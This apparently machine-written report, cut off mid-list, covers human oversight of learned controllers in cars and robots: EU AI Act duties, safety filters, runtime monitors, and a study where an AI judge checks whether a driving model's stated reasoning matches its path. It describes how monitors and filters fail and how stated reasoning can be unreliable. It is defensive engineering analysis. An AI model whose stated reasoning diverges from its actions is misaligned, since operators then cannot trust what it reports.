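# Human oversight and interpretability of AI decisions in safety-critical cyber-physical systems: what scenario-based evaluations can establish

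## The systems, the operator and the claim being tested

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software senses the physical world and acts on it, such as a modern car, aircraft, power grid or factory robot. Engineers used to write the rules linking sensing to action by hand, for example that a car should brake if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a set distance. In a growing number of systems, a learned policy replaces some of these rules. A learned policy is a controller trained on data to map sensor readings to actions, and its designers usually cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in a situation unlike those in the data.

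Such a controller rarely works alone. A safety filter may check each action it proposes and replace any that would break a fixed rule, and a monitor may watch the running system and raise an alarm when a stated condition fails. Often there is also a person in the driver's seat, the cockpit or a control room, whom the manufacturer names as the safeguard that remains if the others fail. The argument that the system is safe enough to use then depends partly on the claim that a person will intervene. One way to test this empirical claim is to put the system and the person through prepared situations and record what happens. Much of what researchers know about how people perform in this role comes from older automation, such as autopilots, that involved no learning. Those findings apply to learned policies only to the extent that the person's task is the same.

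### What the operator does

The operator is the person who supervises the system and can intervene, such as a driver, pilot, remote assistant or control-room worker. In the summer of 2025, Dagstuhl Seminar 25272, a week-long meeting in Germany, brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law to work out what this job involves. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report the results in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

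Sometimes the operator approves each action before it happens, which is called "human in the loop". This suits decisions that can wait, such as taking a power line out of service for maintenance, but it cannot work for a driving policy that issues steering and braking commands many times a second.

With a "human on the loop", the system runs by itself while the operator watches, ready to override it. Drivers of partly automated cars and pilots using autopilot have this role. It is difficult because the operator has nothing to do for long stretches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper that grew out of the seminar, notes that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring because they cannot sustain vigilance.

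An operator may also work remotely and answer requests. One of the seminar's working groups described a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of driverless vehicles in a defined area, but not for watching them continuously. A vehicle in a critical situation contacts the overseer, who has to drop another task and understand a distant street from limited information. The overseer then chooses a route, calls for help or puts the vehicle into a safe state (a condition that keeps risk acceptably low, such as a controlled stop out of traffic). The group left time-critical decisions to the vehicle itself, so a manufacturer that relies on remote assistants cannot also cite them as the safeguard against late braking.

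### Human oversight and its conditions

Langer and colleagues define human oversight as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", typically while the system is running, to mitigate risks sufficiently. They say its effectiveness depends on the overseer's epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

A driver has epistemic access if they can know what matters, for instance that the car has not detected an obstacle and will not slow down. They have causal power if their actions can still change the outcome. A driver with a working brake pedal has a lot of causal power 150 metres from the obstacle and very little at 20 metres. Self-control is command over one's own conduct, which fatigue, alcohol or a phone can take away. A driver has fitting intentions if they want to supervise the car, but not if they have decided that it can manage without them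 and started watching a film.

In a talk at the seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, if a system's design left the operator without the information or time to prevent a crash, the operator was not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people hold the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

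Participants in the seminar also judged effectiveness by outcomes. One working group held that oversight is effective only when it reduces the risks sufficiently, and Gaube and colleagues measure it by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can meet the four conditions and still fall short of this standard, since an attentive, well-informed and well-meaning driver may not prevent enough crashes. The four conditions help explain why oversight failed, but whether it works has to be judged by outcomes. No experiment can settle how much reduction is "sufficient" because, as the seminar's legal working group noted, the threshold requires a normative judgement.

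Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition that are often conflated in safety arguments. The least demanding is handover, where the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where the person intervenes on errors and leaves good decisions alone, and the person and system together do better than either would alone. Evidence that drivers respond well to a takeover request supports a claim about handover, but it is weak support for the claim that drivers will catch errors the car has not announced.

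### Scenarios and the example car

A scenario is a described sequence of events and conditions. The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system is meant to work. A scenario-based evaluation puts the system and its operator through scenarios from the operating domain, in a simulator, on a test track or on the road, and measures what both of them do. The choice of scenarios limits what the results can establish. The seminar's working group on evaluation proposed measuring the AI system's performance both with and without oversight. This comparison should be used more often, because the driver may have contributed nothing to a good result from car and driver together.

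The running example is a car with a learned driving policy, travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and able to brake at 6 m/s². A stationary obstacle lies in its lane, and neither the car's sensors nor the driver can detect it until it is 150 metres away. At constant speed the car would then reach it in 5.4 seconds, but the driver has less time than that to react because the car needs part of the distance to brake.

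### Five links in one claim

"The driver will intervene" sounds like a single prediction about the example car. It holds only if five separate things happen.

1. The problem is detectable. Something the driver could perceive, on the road or on a display, has to distinguish the policy's bad decision from a good one. If the dashboard shows the same calm symbol whether or not the car has registered the obstacle, the driver has only the view through the windscreen.
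2. The operator notices it. The sign may be there while the driver is looking at a phone, or at the wrong part of the display.
3. The operator understands it. A driver can see the obstacle perfectly well and assume that the car has seen it too and is about to brake. This is where interpretability comes in, meaning how well a given person can use what the system shows to predict its behaviour or find its errors.
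4. The operator acts. That takes authority, skill and willingness, and a driver who has sat through many needless warnings may hold back.
5. The action takes effect in time. The brakes have to respond to the pedal, and there has to be enough road left.

Gaube and colleagues make a very similar division. For monitoring to succeed, they require that information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they add that the overseer must be able to act and that the action must be feasible in the situation. Timing falls under more than one of these conditions. It is a separate link here because, in a fast vehicle, an intervention can come too late even when everything else has gone well.

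The links multiply. Write *p*₁ for the probability that the problem is detectable, *p*₂ for the probability that the operator notices it given that it is detectable, and so on, each conditional on all the links before it. The probability that the intervention succeeds is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If each of the five links holds 95 times in 100, the chain holds about 77 times in 100. For the chain to hold 99 times in 100, each link has to hold about 998 times in 1,000. The chain can never be more reliable than its worst link, so even an excellent display cannot help a driver who has no time to respond.

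These probabilities are conditional, which matters when such a figure is assembled from separate studies. The fifth probability depends on when the driver notices the obstacle, the second link, as well as on whether they notice it at all, because a driver who notices late has less road left when they brake. Reaction times from volunteers who knew a hazard was coming should therefore not be combined with noticing rates from drivers who did not know.

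The formula counts only the interventions that were needed, so it also leaves out the harm that unnecessary ones can do, as when a driver brakes hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. In that model, an operator who steps in more readily misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms. An evaluation therefore needs scenarios in which the policy is right and the operator should not intervene.

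Where there is a crew, a second person can sometimes repair a broken link. *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simulated Boeing 727 flight that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had described earlier. None of the aircraft's automation used machine learning. An air traffic controller gave the crew a new radio frequency, and the captain, who was handling communications, did not give the required readback. The first officer looked at the captain, got a puzzled look back, and supplied the number. About half a minute later the captain missed the end of an instruction to speed up the climb, and the first officer supplied that too. The first repair came about six seconds after the controller began to speak. That was soon enough for a change of frequency, but the example car would have hit the obstacle by then, and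 its driver may be alone.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The duty is in Article 14. In the consolidated text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The provider (the developer) either builds these measures in or specifies them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. The system must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

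- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine puts out;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at the Dagstuhl seminar that private end-users have no oversight duty under the Act. These users would seem to include people driving their own cars.

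Article 14 deals reasonably well with detecting, understanding and acting, but it is weak on the fifth link. It sets no minimum time for the operator and no rate at which interventions must succeed. The duty is to enable people to oversee, and a manufacturer could try to meet it with a good interface and a stop button. A regulator could use the word "effectively" to ask for more. Lauber-Rönsberg listed the conditions for effective oversight among the questions still to be discussed.

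These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amended article does not mention retraining, so a company that regularly updates a learned policy may have to argue over whether an update counts as a significant design change.

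The rules for cars are different again. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists motor vehicles in Section B, along with rail, marine equipment, unmanned aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Article 2(2) applies only a handful of the Act's provisions to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. Carmakers will therefore not have to comply with Article 14 directly, in 2028 or later.

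The Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, affect the carmaker indirectly. The provisions in activemind.legal's *Article 107* and in *Article 109* amend two EU regulations on the approval of motor vehicles. When the Commission adopts certain detailed rules about AI safety components under those regulations, it must take the Act's requirements "into account". A learned driving policy is such a component, since its failure would endanger people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* contains a parallel provision for civil aviation, which the 2026 regulation extended to further parts of aviation law. This matters most for crewed aircraft, because the aviation entry in Section B covers only unmanned ones.

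"Taken into account" is a loose obligation. The recitals of the 2026 regulation use stronger wording, stating that the sector laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but recitals do not bind in the way that articles do. The obligation is firmer for machinery, which includes many industrial robots. The Commission must adopt rules that reflect the relevant requirements, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

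The 2026 regulation also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow trials of Section B systems in real-world conditions. One stated purpose of these trials is to verify conformity with Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. A road trial of the example car could therefore assess its driver's oversight against Article 14, even though that article does not bind the car's maker.

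## Constraining a learned policy so that its limits can be stated

Engineers can limit what an unpredictable policy does by placing a safety filter between it and the brakes. The filter enforces a constraint, which is an explicit limit on the actions or states the policy may produce. A constraint can be short enough to write down.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) divides a safety filter into three parts. A fallback policy supplies a safe alternative such as braking, a monitor calculates how much margin would remain after the proposed action, and an intervention scheme decides which command reaches the machine. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing schemes either pass the policy's command or replace it entirely. The main designs are shields, control barrier functions and the Simplex arrangement.

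### Shields

A shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed shielding for policies that learn by trial and error. Building and using a shield takes four steps.

1. Engineers write the safety requirement as a temporal logic specification, a formula that says what must hold over time.
2. They make a coarse model of the car and its surroundings with a finite number of states, for example the gap in steps of 10 metres. The model has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real surroundings might do.
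3. A program treats the model as a game between the car and its surroundings. It finds every state from which the car can stay safe whatever the surroundings do next.
4. While the car is running, the shield permits only actions that lead to another of these states.

The third step extends the shield to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. The example car in this report needs 64 metres to stop from 100 km/h. At 70 metres from the obstacle it has broken no rule, but another half-second at the same speed would bring it to 56 metres, too close to stop in time. The shield therefore prevents the car from holding its speed at 70 metres.

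A shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a software tool that supports both. The user sets the probability with which the requirement must hold, so a shield's guarantee can be a stated probability rather than certainty. In either case, the guarantee depends on a model that covers what really happens and on a correct reading of the current state.

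### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. A suitable choice for the example car is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *d* is the gap to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the braking limit. The second term is the distance the car needs to stop, so *h* is the road that would be left over if it braked as hard as it could from now on. At 100 km/h and 150 metres, *h* is about 86 metres.

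*On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) points out that *h* is not a control barrier function if the control input has no direct effect on the rate of change of *h*. This rules out a simpler function such as *d* − 10, for "stay at least 10 metres away", because the gap closes at the car's current speed, which braking changes only over time. Including the stopping distance in *h* solves this problem.

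The filter then requires d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, where *α* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and so it never becomes negative. For a stationary obstacle the gap changes at the rate −*v*, and the speed changes at the rate *u*, the acceleration, which is negative during braking. This gives

d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*),

and the requirement becomes

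*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

With *b* = 6 m/s² and *α* = 0.5 per second, a car still travelling at 100 km/h has the following limits.

| Gap to the obstacle | Stopping margin *h* | Highest acceleration the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 86 m | +3.3 m/s² |
| 120 m | 56 m | 0 (cruising is just allowed) |
| 100 m | 36 m | −2.1 m/s² |
| 80 m | 16 m | −4.3 m/s² |
| 64 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² (full braking) |

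In practice the car would have slowed before it reached the lower rows, because the filter requires braking from about 120 metres. The constant *α* sets this distance, since braking must start 1/*α* seconds (here 2 seconds) before the last moment at which full braking would still work. With *α* = 2 per second, the car could cruise down to 78 metres but would then brake more sharply.

As long as *h* is not negative, even if it starts at zero, the formula never requires more than the braking limit, so the car can always comply. If a parked lorry first becomes visible at 60 metres, however, *h* is already negative and braking alone cannot prevent the collision. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the theory, treats actuator limits as a separate problem because a function that looks safe on paper may require more braking than the machine can deliver.

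### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex arrangement uses two complete controllers, the learned policy and a simpler backup that engineers have verified. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) explains that the policy stays in charge if its command would leave the system in a set of states from which it can remain safe. Otherwise the backup takes over. Engineers can define that set in advance, or they can have the system simulate the backup a short time ahead and check that it breaks no limits. The simulation is easier to set up but takes more computing while the system runs.

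The example car's backup controller could simply brake fully in its lane. If the system checks ten times a second, the car covers 2.8 metres between checks, so the system has to switch to the backup while the gap is still at least 67 metres. The driver would feel nothing unusual until the switch, and then the full braking of 6 m/s². Some designs are less abrupt. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, for example, tracks the same stopping margin as *h* and blends the policy's command with a braking command when the margin falls below a threshold.

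Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup controller works from every state in which it may have to take over. Verifying this is a much smaller task than verifying a neural network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a Simplex layer for systems that contain very large general-purpose networks. They think such networks are so large that proving things about them directly is severely difficult, and they would focus formal reasoning on the parts whose correctness engineers can specify and check.

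### What the guarantees assume about the model and the sensors

Each of these guarantees is proved for a model, and two small errors in the example show how much depends on that model being accurate. Suppose the filter assumes a braking limit of 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the tyres allow only 4 m/s². The filter still begins braking gently at 120 metres. It first commands more than 4 m/s² with about 50 metres left, when the car already needs 54 metres to stop. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h.

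If the road is dry but the sensors overestimate the gap by 20 metres throughout the approach, the filter brings the car towards a stopping point 20 metres too far on, and the car hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h. The *h* that the filter calculates never falls below zero, so its log would record no violation. If the sensors miss the obstacle, there is no *d* to put into the formula and the filter passes every command. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not treat a doubtful reading as fact.

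*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested this weakness in simulated drone traffic. A learned policy told each drone once a second to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, so as to stay 100 metres from the others. The researchers corrupted the drones' satellite position data by up to 60 metres, choosing the errors that best concealed danger, and compared two remedies. Both first estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the corrupted data. One remedy, a barrier-function filter, used this estimate to override the policy's unsafe commands. The other gave the estimate to the policy as its input and did not override its commands.

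The barrier filter made almost no difference. Correcting the inputs reduced the average number of near collisions per episode from 0.24 to 0.02, but when the positions were accurate, the same correction raised it from 0.02 to 0.08. Zongo and Wei say the filter failed because it judged one second at a time and disrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. They had also designed the barrier by hand and added it to a policy trained without one, so the result does not show that barrier filters fail in general. They note that only the action filter comes with a guarantee that does not depend on the policy, which a certification authority may insist on. An evaluator should therefore ask for measured collision rates as well as the proof, because the filter did not help here despite its guarantee.

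Results are more favourable for robot arms. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports on a filter that estimated the position and shape of moving hazards from simulated camera and depth images. Among the episodes flagged for disturbing a hazard, 82% involved recorded contact without the filter and 48% with it. This is an improvement, but it is far from the complete avoidance that a barrier function guarantees when *h* is known exactly.

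A correct reading can also go out of date before a command based on it takes effect. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a stopped conveyor. A planner proposes to restart it and the command passes its checks, but an operator pauses the line to clear a jam before the command arrives. The command is still well formed, and it could now restart the belt while someone is working on it. In their experiments, checks against a copy of the plant's state always left a window in which a pause could be missed, in some cases more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state closed that window. The window is a serious flaw for human oversight because the machine may move even when the operator has done everything right.

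### Does the operator need to know only the envelope?

Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a shield's guarantee does not depend on the inner workings of the learning algorithm. This supports an attractive argument that the driver need not understand the network if the shield keeps the car within known limits whatever the policy does. The driver would need to know only that the car never drives too fast to stop within the clear road it has detected.

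The envelope does give the driver something to check. A driver who knows the example car's rule can predict that the car will be braking noticeably at 100 metres from a stationary obstacle. If it is not, something is wrong, and the most likely explanation is that the car has not detected the obstacle. The driver can infer this without knowing anything about neural networks, but may not do so in time. At 100 km/h the car goes from 100 metres to the last possible braking point in 1.3 seconds, and the driver has to judge the distance by eye. Whether people can apply formal rules correctly even without time pressure has to be tested experimentally.

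The argument also assumes that the envelope is simple. A single stopping rule is simple, but a real car would need rules for pedestrians, junctions, lane edges and following traffic, and some of them would conflict. Some barrier functions are themselves learned from data, which leaves the operator again relying on a function that nobody can state in a sentence. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor for these functions, whose alarm means that the barrier may no longer apply.

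Even a simple envelope describes only what will not happen. The example car may brake early, change lane or stop half a kilometre short of the obstacle, and *h* stays positive throughout. Stopping on an empty-looking motorway satisfies the rule but may cause a collision from behind. The envelope also does not explain why the car acts as it does. A driver who feels the car slow down cannot tell whether the policy has detected an obstacle or misread a sign, or whether the filter has intervened. Knowing the envelope can help a driver catch a breach of it, but it does not help with bad decisions inside it, which a driver responsible for catching errors must also notice.

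### What the operator sees when the filter steps in

A filter that intervenes gently is hard to notice. If the example car begins to slow at 120 metres, the driver feels the same deceleration whether the policy or the filter caused it. Passengers will like this, but it makes it harder for the person supervising the policy to tell how well it is working.

Suppose a software update makes the policy slower to respond to stopped vehicles. The filter had to start the braking on 2 approaches in 100 before the update and on 30 in 100 afterwards. Every approach still ends in a smooth stop, so the driver grows more confident even though the policy has become worse. Then dirt covers the filter's sensor, the filter can no longer compensate, and the car brakes late for the first time. In terms of the five links set out earlier, the deterioration was never detectable, however attentive the driver was.

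Older automation has shown the same pattern. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, cite a long-standing finding that automatic systems can compensate for a developing fault while giving the operator too little information to diagnose it. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where flight-control software that was not learned repeatedly intervened on faulty sensor data, with catastrophic consequences. An override is safe only if the filter has better information than whoever it overrules.

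There is some evidence that policies come to depend on their filters. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies under various arrangements, tested them with the filter on and off, and concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. In one variant of a pendulum-balancing task in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps, so it was effectively the controller. The results in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) are more encouraging. Its robot policies trained with the same filter they would have in use and learned to avoid actions that would trigger unnecessary overrides. These results are compatible, since a policy may seldom trigger its filter and still be dangerous without it. A low override rate is therefore not enough to show that a policy is sound, and evaluators should also run the policy in simulation with the filter off.

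One remedy is to show the operator each correction. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a study with 83 drivers in a racing simulator, where visual cues grew with the size of the safety filter's intervention. The filter corrected the human driver, not a learned policy. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a user study of remotely controlled robots, in which operators felt less in control when assistance departed from what they intended. They tended to prefer either a transparent, predictable mode or guidance that consistently stayed within the safety constraints.

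The other remedy is a record for the people who maintain the system. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose that every safety-relevant event should log the command the policy proposed, the command that left the filter, and the software version. With this log, the maintainers in the imagined example would have seen within days that overrides had jumped from 2 to 30. Keeping the log takes little effort, and without it a trial cannot show whether good results come from the policy or the filter.

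### Compiling written rules into guards

Engineers wrote the constraints described so far as mathematics. Most safety rules in factories and laboratories are written as sentences in manuals, and several groups are trying to turn them into filters automatically.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, did this for laboratory robots. A language model reads a rule, for example that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, and fills in a form with six fields:

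- the type of constraint, here chemical incompatibility;
- the substances concerned;
- the actions to which the rule applies, such as pouring and mixing;
- the condition to check, here whether the destination container already holds an incompatible substance;
- the severity of a violation;
- the response, here to block the action.

A compiler turns the completed form into a runtime guard. The guard checks each action the robot proposes against the current contents, volumes and temperatures of the containers, then allows, modifies or blocks the action. The language model is not used once the robot is moving, so people can inspect the form before anyone relies on it.

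The first test replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe situations. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 7 of the safe ones. With forms that human annotators had filled in, the guards caught 54, so translation accounted for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. The other 16 were due to the limits of the form. They involved hazards for which the compiler had no kind of check, such as reactions that release heat, so reading the rules better would not have caught them.

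In the study's main result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% when the full translator replaced an untrained one. The robots had guards in both cases, so the difference measures the benefit of better translation, not of the guards themselves. A smaller experiment compared the robot with and without protection in a pouring task designed to provoke errors. Protection reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised task completion from 10% to 40% of episodes. Limiting the arm's position and speed alone reduced violations to 0.9, so the chemistry rules contributed less. All the tests took place in simulation, and LabGuard's motion limits are modelled on barrier functions but do not carry their full guarantee.

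The translator reproduced the exact condition to be checked only 23% of the time on rules from kinds of documents it had not seen in training. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, which is largely why the guards worked as well as they did. The errors in the conditions matter for oversight because a laboratory worker who has read the manual may be wrong about what the robot enforces. Operators should see the compiled rule as well as the sentence it came from.

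Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a broader layer for robots that combines a rule base people can inspect with monitoring, recovery and human override. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, but detected only 61.3% of violations that arose during a task. When conditions drifted mid-task, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Checking a request against a list of permissions is evidently much easier than noticing that a permitted action has become dangerous, and operators of moving machines usually face the second problem.

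### Counting the hazards that have a barrier

The 16 cases that LabGuard could not express raise the question of how many of a system's serious hazards have any protection apart from the learned policy. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang and colleagues propose measuring this as enforcement coverage, the share of hazards judged intolerable in the engineers' risk assessment that have a barrier that does not rely on the policy to act. Safety-rated emergency stops, mechanical interlocks, independent speed limits and independently evaluated safety filters all qualify as barriers.

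An invented list for the example car might look like this.

| Critical hazard | Barrier independent of the policy |
|---|---|
| Hitting a stationary obstacle | Braking filter with its own radar |
| Driving too fast for the operating domain | Speed limiter |
| Moving off with a door open | Door interlock |
| Drifting into oncoming traffic | None |
| Braking hard with a lorry close behind | None |

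Coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Yang and colleagues stress that this figure does not measure remaining risk, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing and timing. If the braking filter took its distances from the policy's own camera network, one failure could disable both the filter and the policy, and a cautious assessor would count only 2 out of 5. The figure is also easy to inflate. Listing each of the car's four doors as a separate hazard would raise it to 6 out of 8, or 75%, without making anyone safer, so the list itself is more informative than the percentage.

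In the last two rows, the car's safety depends only on the learned policy and the driver. Retraining the policy can invalidate the evidence for these rows, whereas the first three rows mainly need new tests when the barrier, its sensors or the operating domain changes. A manufacturer that names the driver as the safeguard should therefore first test the driver's response to oncoming traffic and close-following lorries, and repeat those tests after each significant update.

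## Monitors, alarms and what an alarm tells the operator

A monitor can help with hazards that no independent barrier covers, such as drifting into oncoming traffic, but unlike a safety filter, it does not correct individual commands. How much an alarm helps the driver depends on what the monitor measures, how early it responds and how often it is right.

### Rules in temporal logic

The most transparent monitors check a written rule. Many safety rules cover a stretch of time, and engineers write these in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measured quantities that change. Its main operators are "always", which requires a condition to hold at every moment in a time window, and "eventually", which requires it to hold at least once in the window.

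Such a formula is either true or false, but it also has a robustness, a number for how far the system is from breaking the rule or how badly it has broken it. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, give the standard definition:

- For a single condition at one moment, such as "the margin is at least 10 metres", the robustness is the margin minus 10.
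- For "always", it is the lowest value in the window.
- For "eventually", it is the highest value in the window.
- For two conditions joined by "and", it is the lower of their values, and for "or" the higher.

A rule might require the example car's stopping margin (the gap minus the braking distance) to stay at or above 10 metres for 4 seconds. In one scenario, the car brakes late and the monitor samples the margin once a second.

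| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping margin | 36 m | 21 m | 12 m | 7 m |
| Margin minus 10 m | 26 m | 11 m | 2 m | −3 m |

The robustness is min(26, 11, 2, −3) = −3 metres, so the car broke the rule by 3 metres. It can still stop with 7 metres to spare, because the rule includes a buffer. The four values average +9 metres, which would have hidden the violation.

Four samples do not show what the system did between them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* points out that a system can cross a limit after one reading and come back within it before the next.

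A monitor that looks back over the last 4 seconds finds the violation here only at the fourth sample. Hoxha and colleagues chose this kind of rule because it needs no forecast. To warn earlier, a monitor has to predict the next few seconds and calculate the robustness of the prediction. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does this for a range of possible paths and triggers an override if the worst robustness is negative. Like a safety filter, neither kind of monitor can detect an obstacle that the sensors have missed. Operators may also misread such formulas.

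### Unfamiliar inputs and predicted failures

Many bad decisions break no written rule, so some monitors look for inputs unlike those in the training data. One design uses a network that compresses ordinary camera images and rebuilds them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error raises the alarm. The alarm means only that the scene looks unusual. It may go off for a lorry with odd paintwork and miss a dangerous manoeuvre on an ordinary-looking road.

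In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested two versions of such a detector, SelfOracle, on 100 paths planned by a driving model. One version flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged 3 safe paths and no unsafe ones. The researchers had adapted the detector to their simulator, so it might do better in its original setting.

Other monitors estimate the probability of a particular bad outcome. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on the ground. The monitor estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle, and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. Where the data leave the vehicles' behaviour uncertain, the monitor uses the highest probability consistent with the data. This makes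 missed dangers less likely but causes more false alarms.

A failure predictor can also use the policy's internal activity. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, because the later part shows a task that has already failed, which doesn't help with early warning. On a real robot, it scored 48% for early detection on familiar tasks and 26% on an unfamiliar one. A perfect monitor would score 100% and one that raised alarms at random about 20%, so its warnings on the unfamiliar task were little better than random.

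### Checking stated reasoning against the planned path

Some recent driving models output a sentence of reasoning along with each planned path, for example that the car will move left to avoid a bin in its lane. If the path goes right, something is wrong. Yu and colleagues tested whether a monitor could use such mismatches. They collected 150 pairs of sentence and path from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model made by Nvidia, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

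They first checked the sentences by hand and judged 50 of the 150 unreliable. In 43 of these, the scene did not support the sentence. One described a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. The sentences were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but only 16 of 42 lane changes. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match the planned path.

The monitor uses a second AI model, the judge, to score the match from 1 to 5, and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. When the judge received only the path's coordinates, it often classified a bend in the road as a lane change. Adding the path's position relative to the lane improved the results of all four judges tested. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then detected 21 of the 26 mismatches, up from 18, and its false alarms fell from 15 to 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

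A mismatch between a path and its sentence is a warning sign, but most mismatched paths were safe. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. With Opus 5.5 as judge, the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe paths it missed matched their sentences, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have passed them. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the same monitor flagged 7.

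Speed is a serious problem because the driving model makes a new plan ten times a second. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds, during which the example car travels 104 metres. If the check began when the obstacle came into view at 150 metres, the car would be 46 metres from it when the verdict arrived, too late to stop. A faster model, Jev 1.14, took about 0.1 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. The researchers did not time Opus 5.5.

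The results also depend on the researchers having first removed the unreliable sentences by hand. In a moving car, a false sentence with a matching path would pass the check. No alarm affected the driving in these tests, so the tests do not show that the monitor would prevent crashes.

### Setting the threshold, and what the guarantees cover

A written rule already specifies its limit, but a monitor that produces a score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Many designers set this threshold using conformal prediction, which uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

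1. Record a number of successful runs, say 99.
2. Note the highest score the monitor reached in each.
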